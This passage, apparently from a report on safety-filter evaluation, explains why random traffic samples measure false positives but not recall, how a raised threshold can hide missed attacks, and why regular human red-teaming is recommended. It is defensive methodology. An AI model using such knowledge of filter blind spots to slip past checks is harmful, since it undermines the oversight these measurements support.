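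Labelling recent traffic is more reliable, but a random sample is useful mainly for measuring false positives. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains one harmful request on average, which is too few to estimate recall. A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false positives and not see from the sample that the filter had started to miss attacks. Estimating recall requires a separate set of recent attacks, such as those from red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues recommend repeating human red-teaming regularly, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can tune a system to a limited set of cases.
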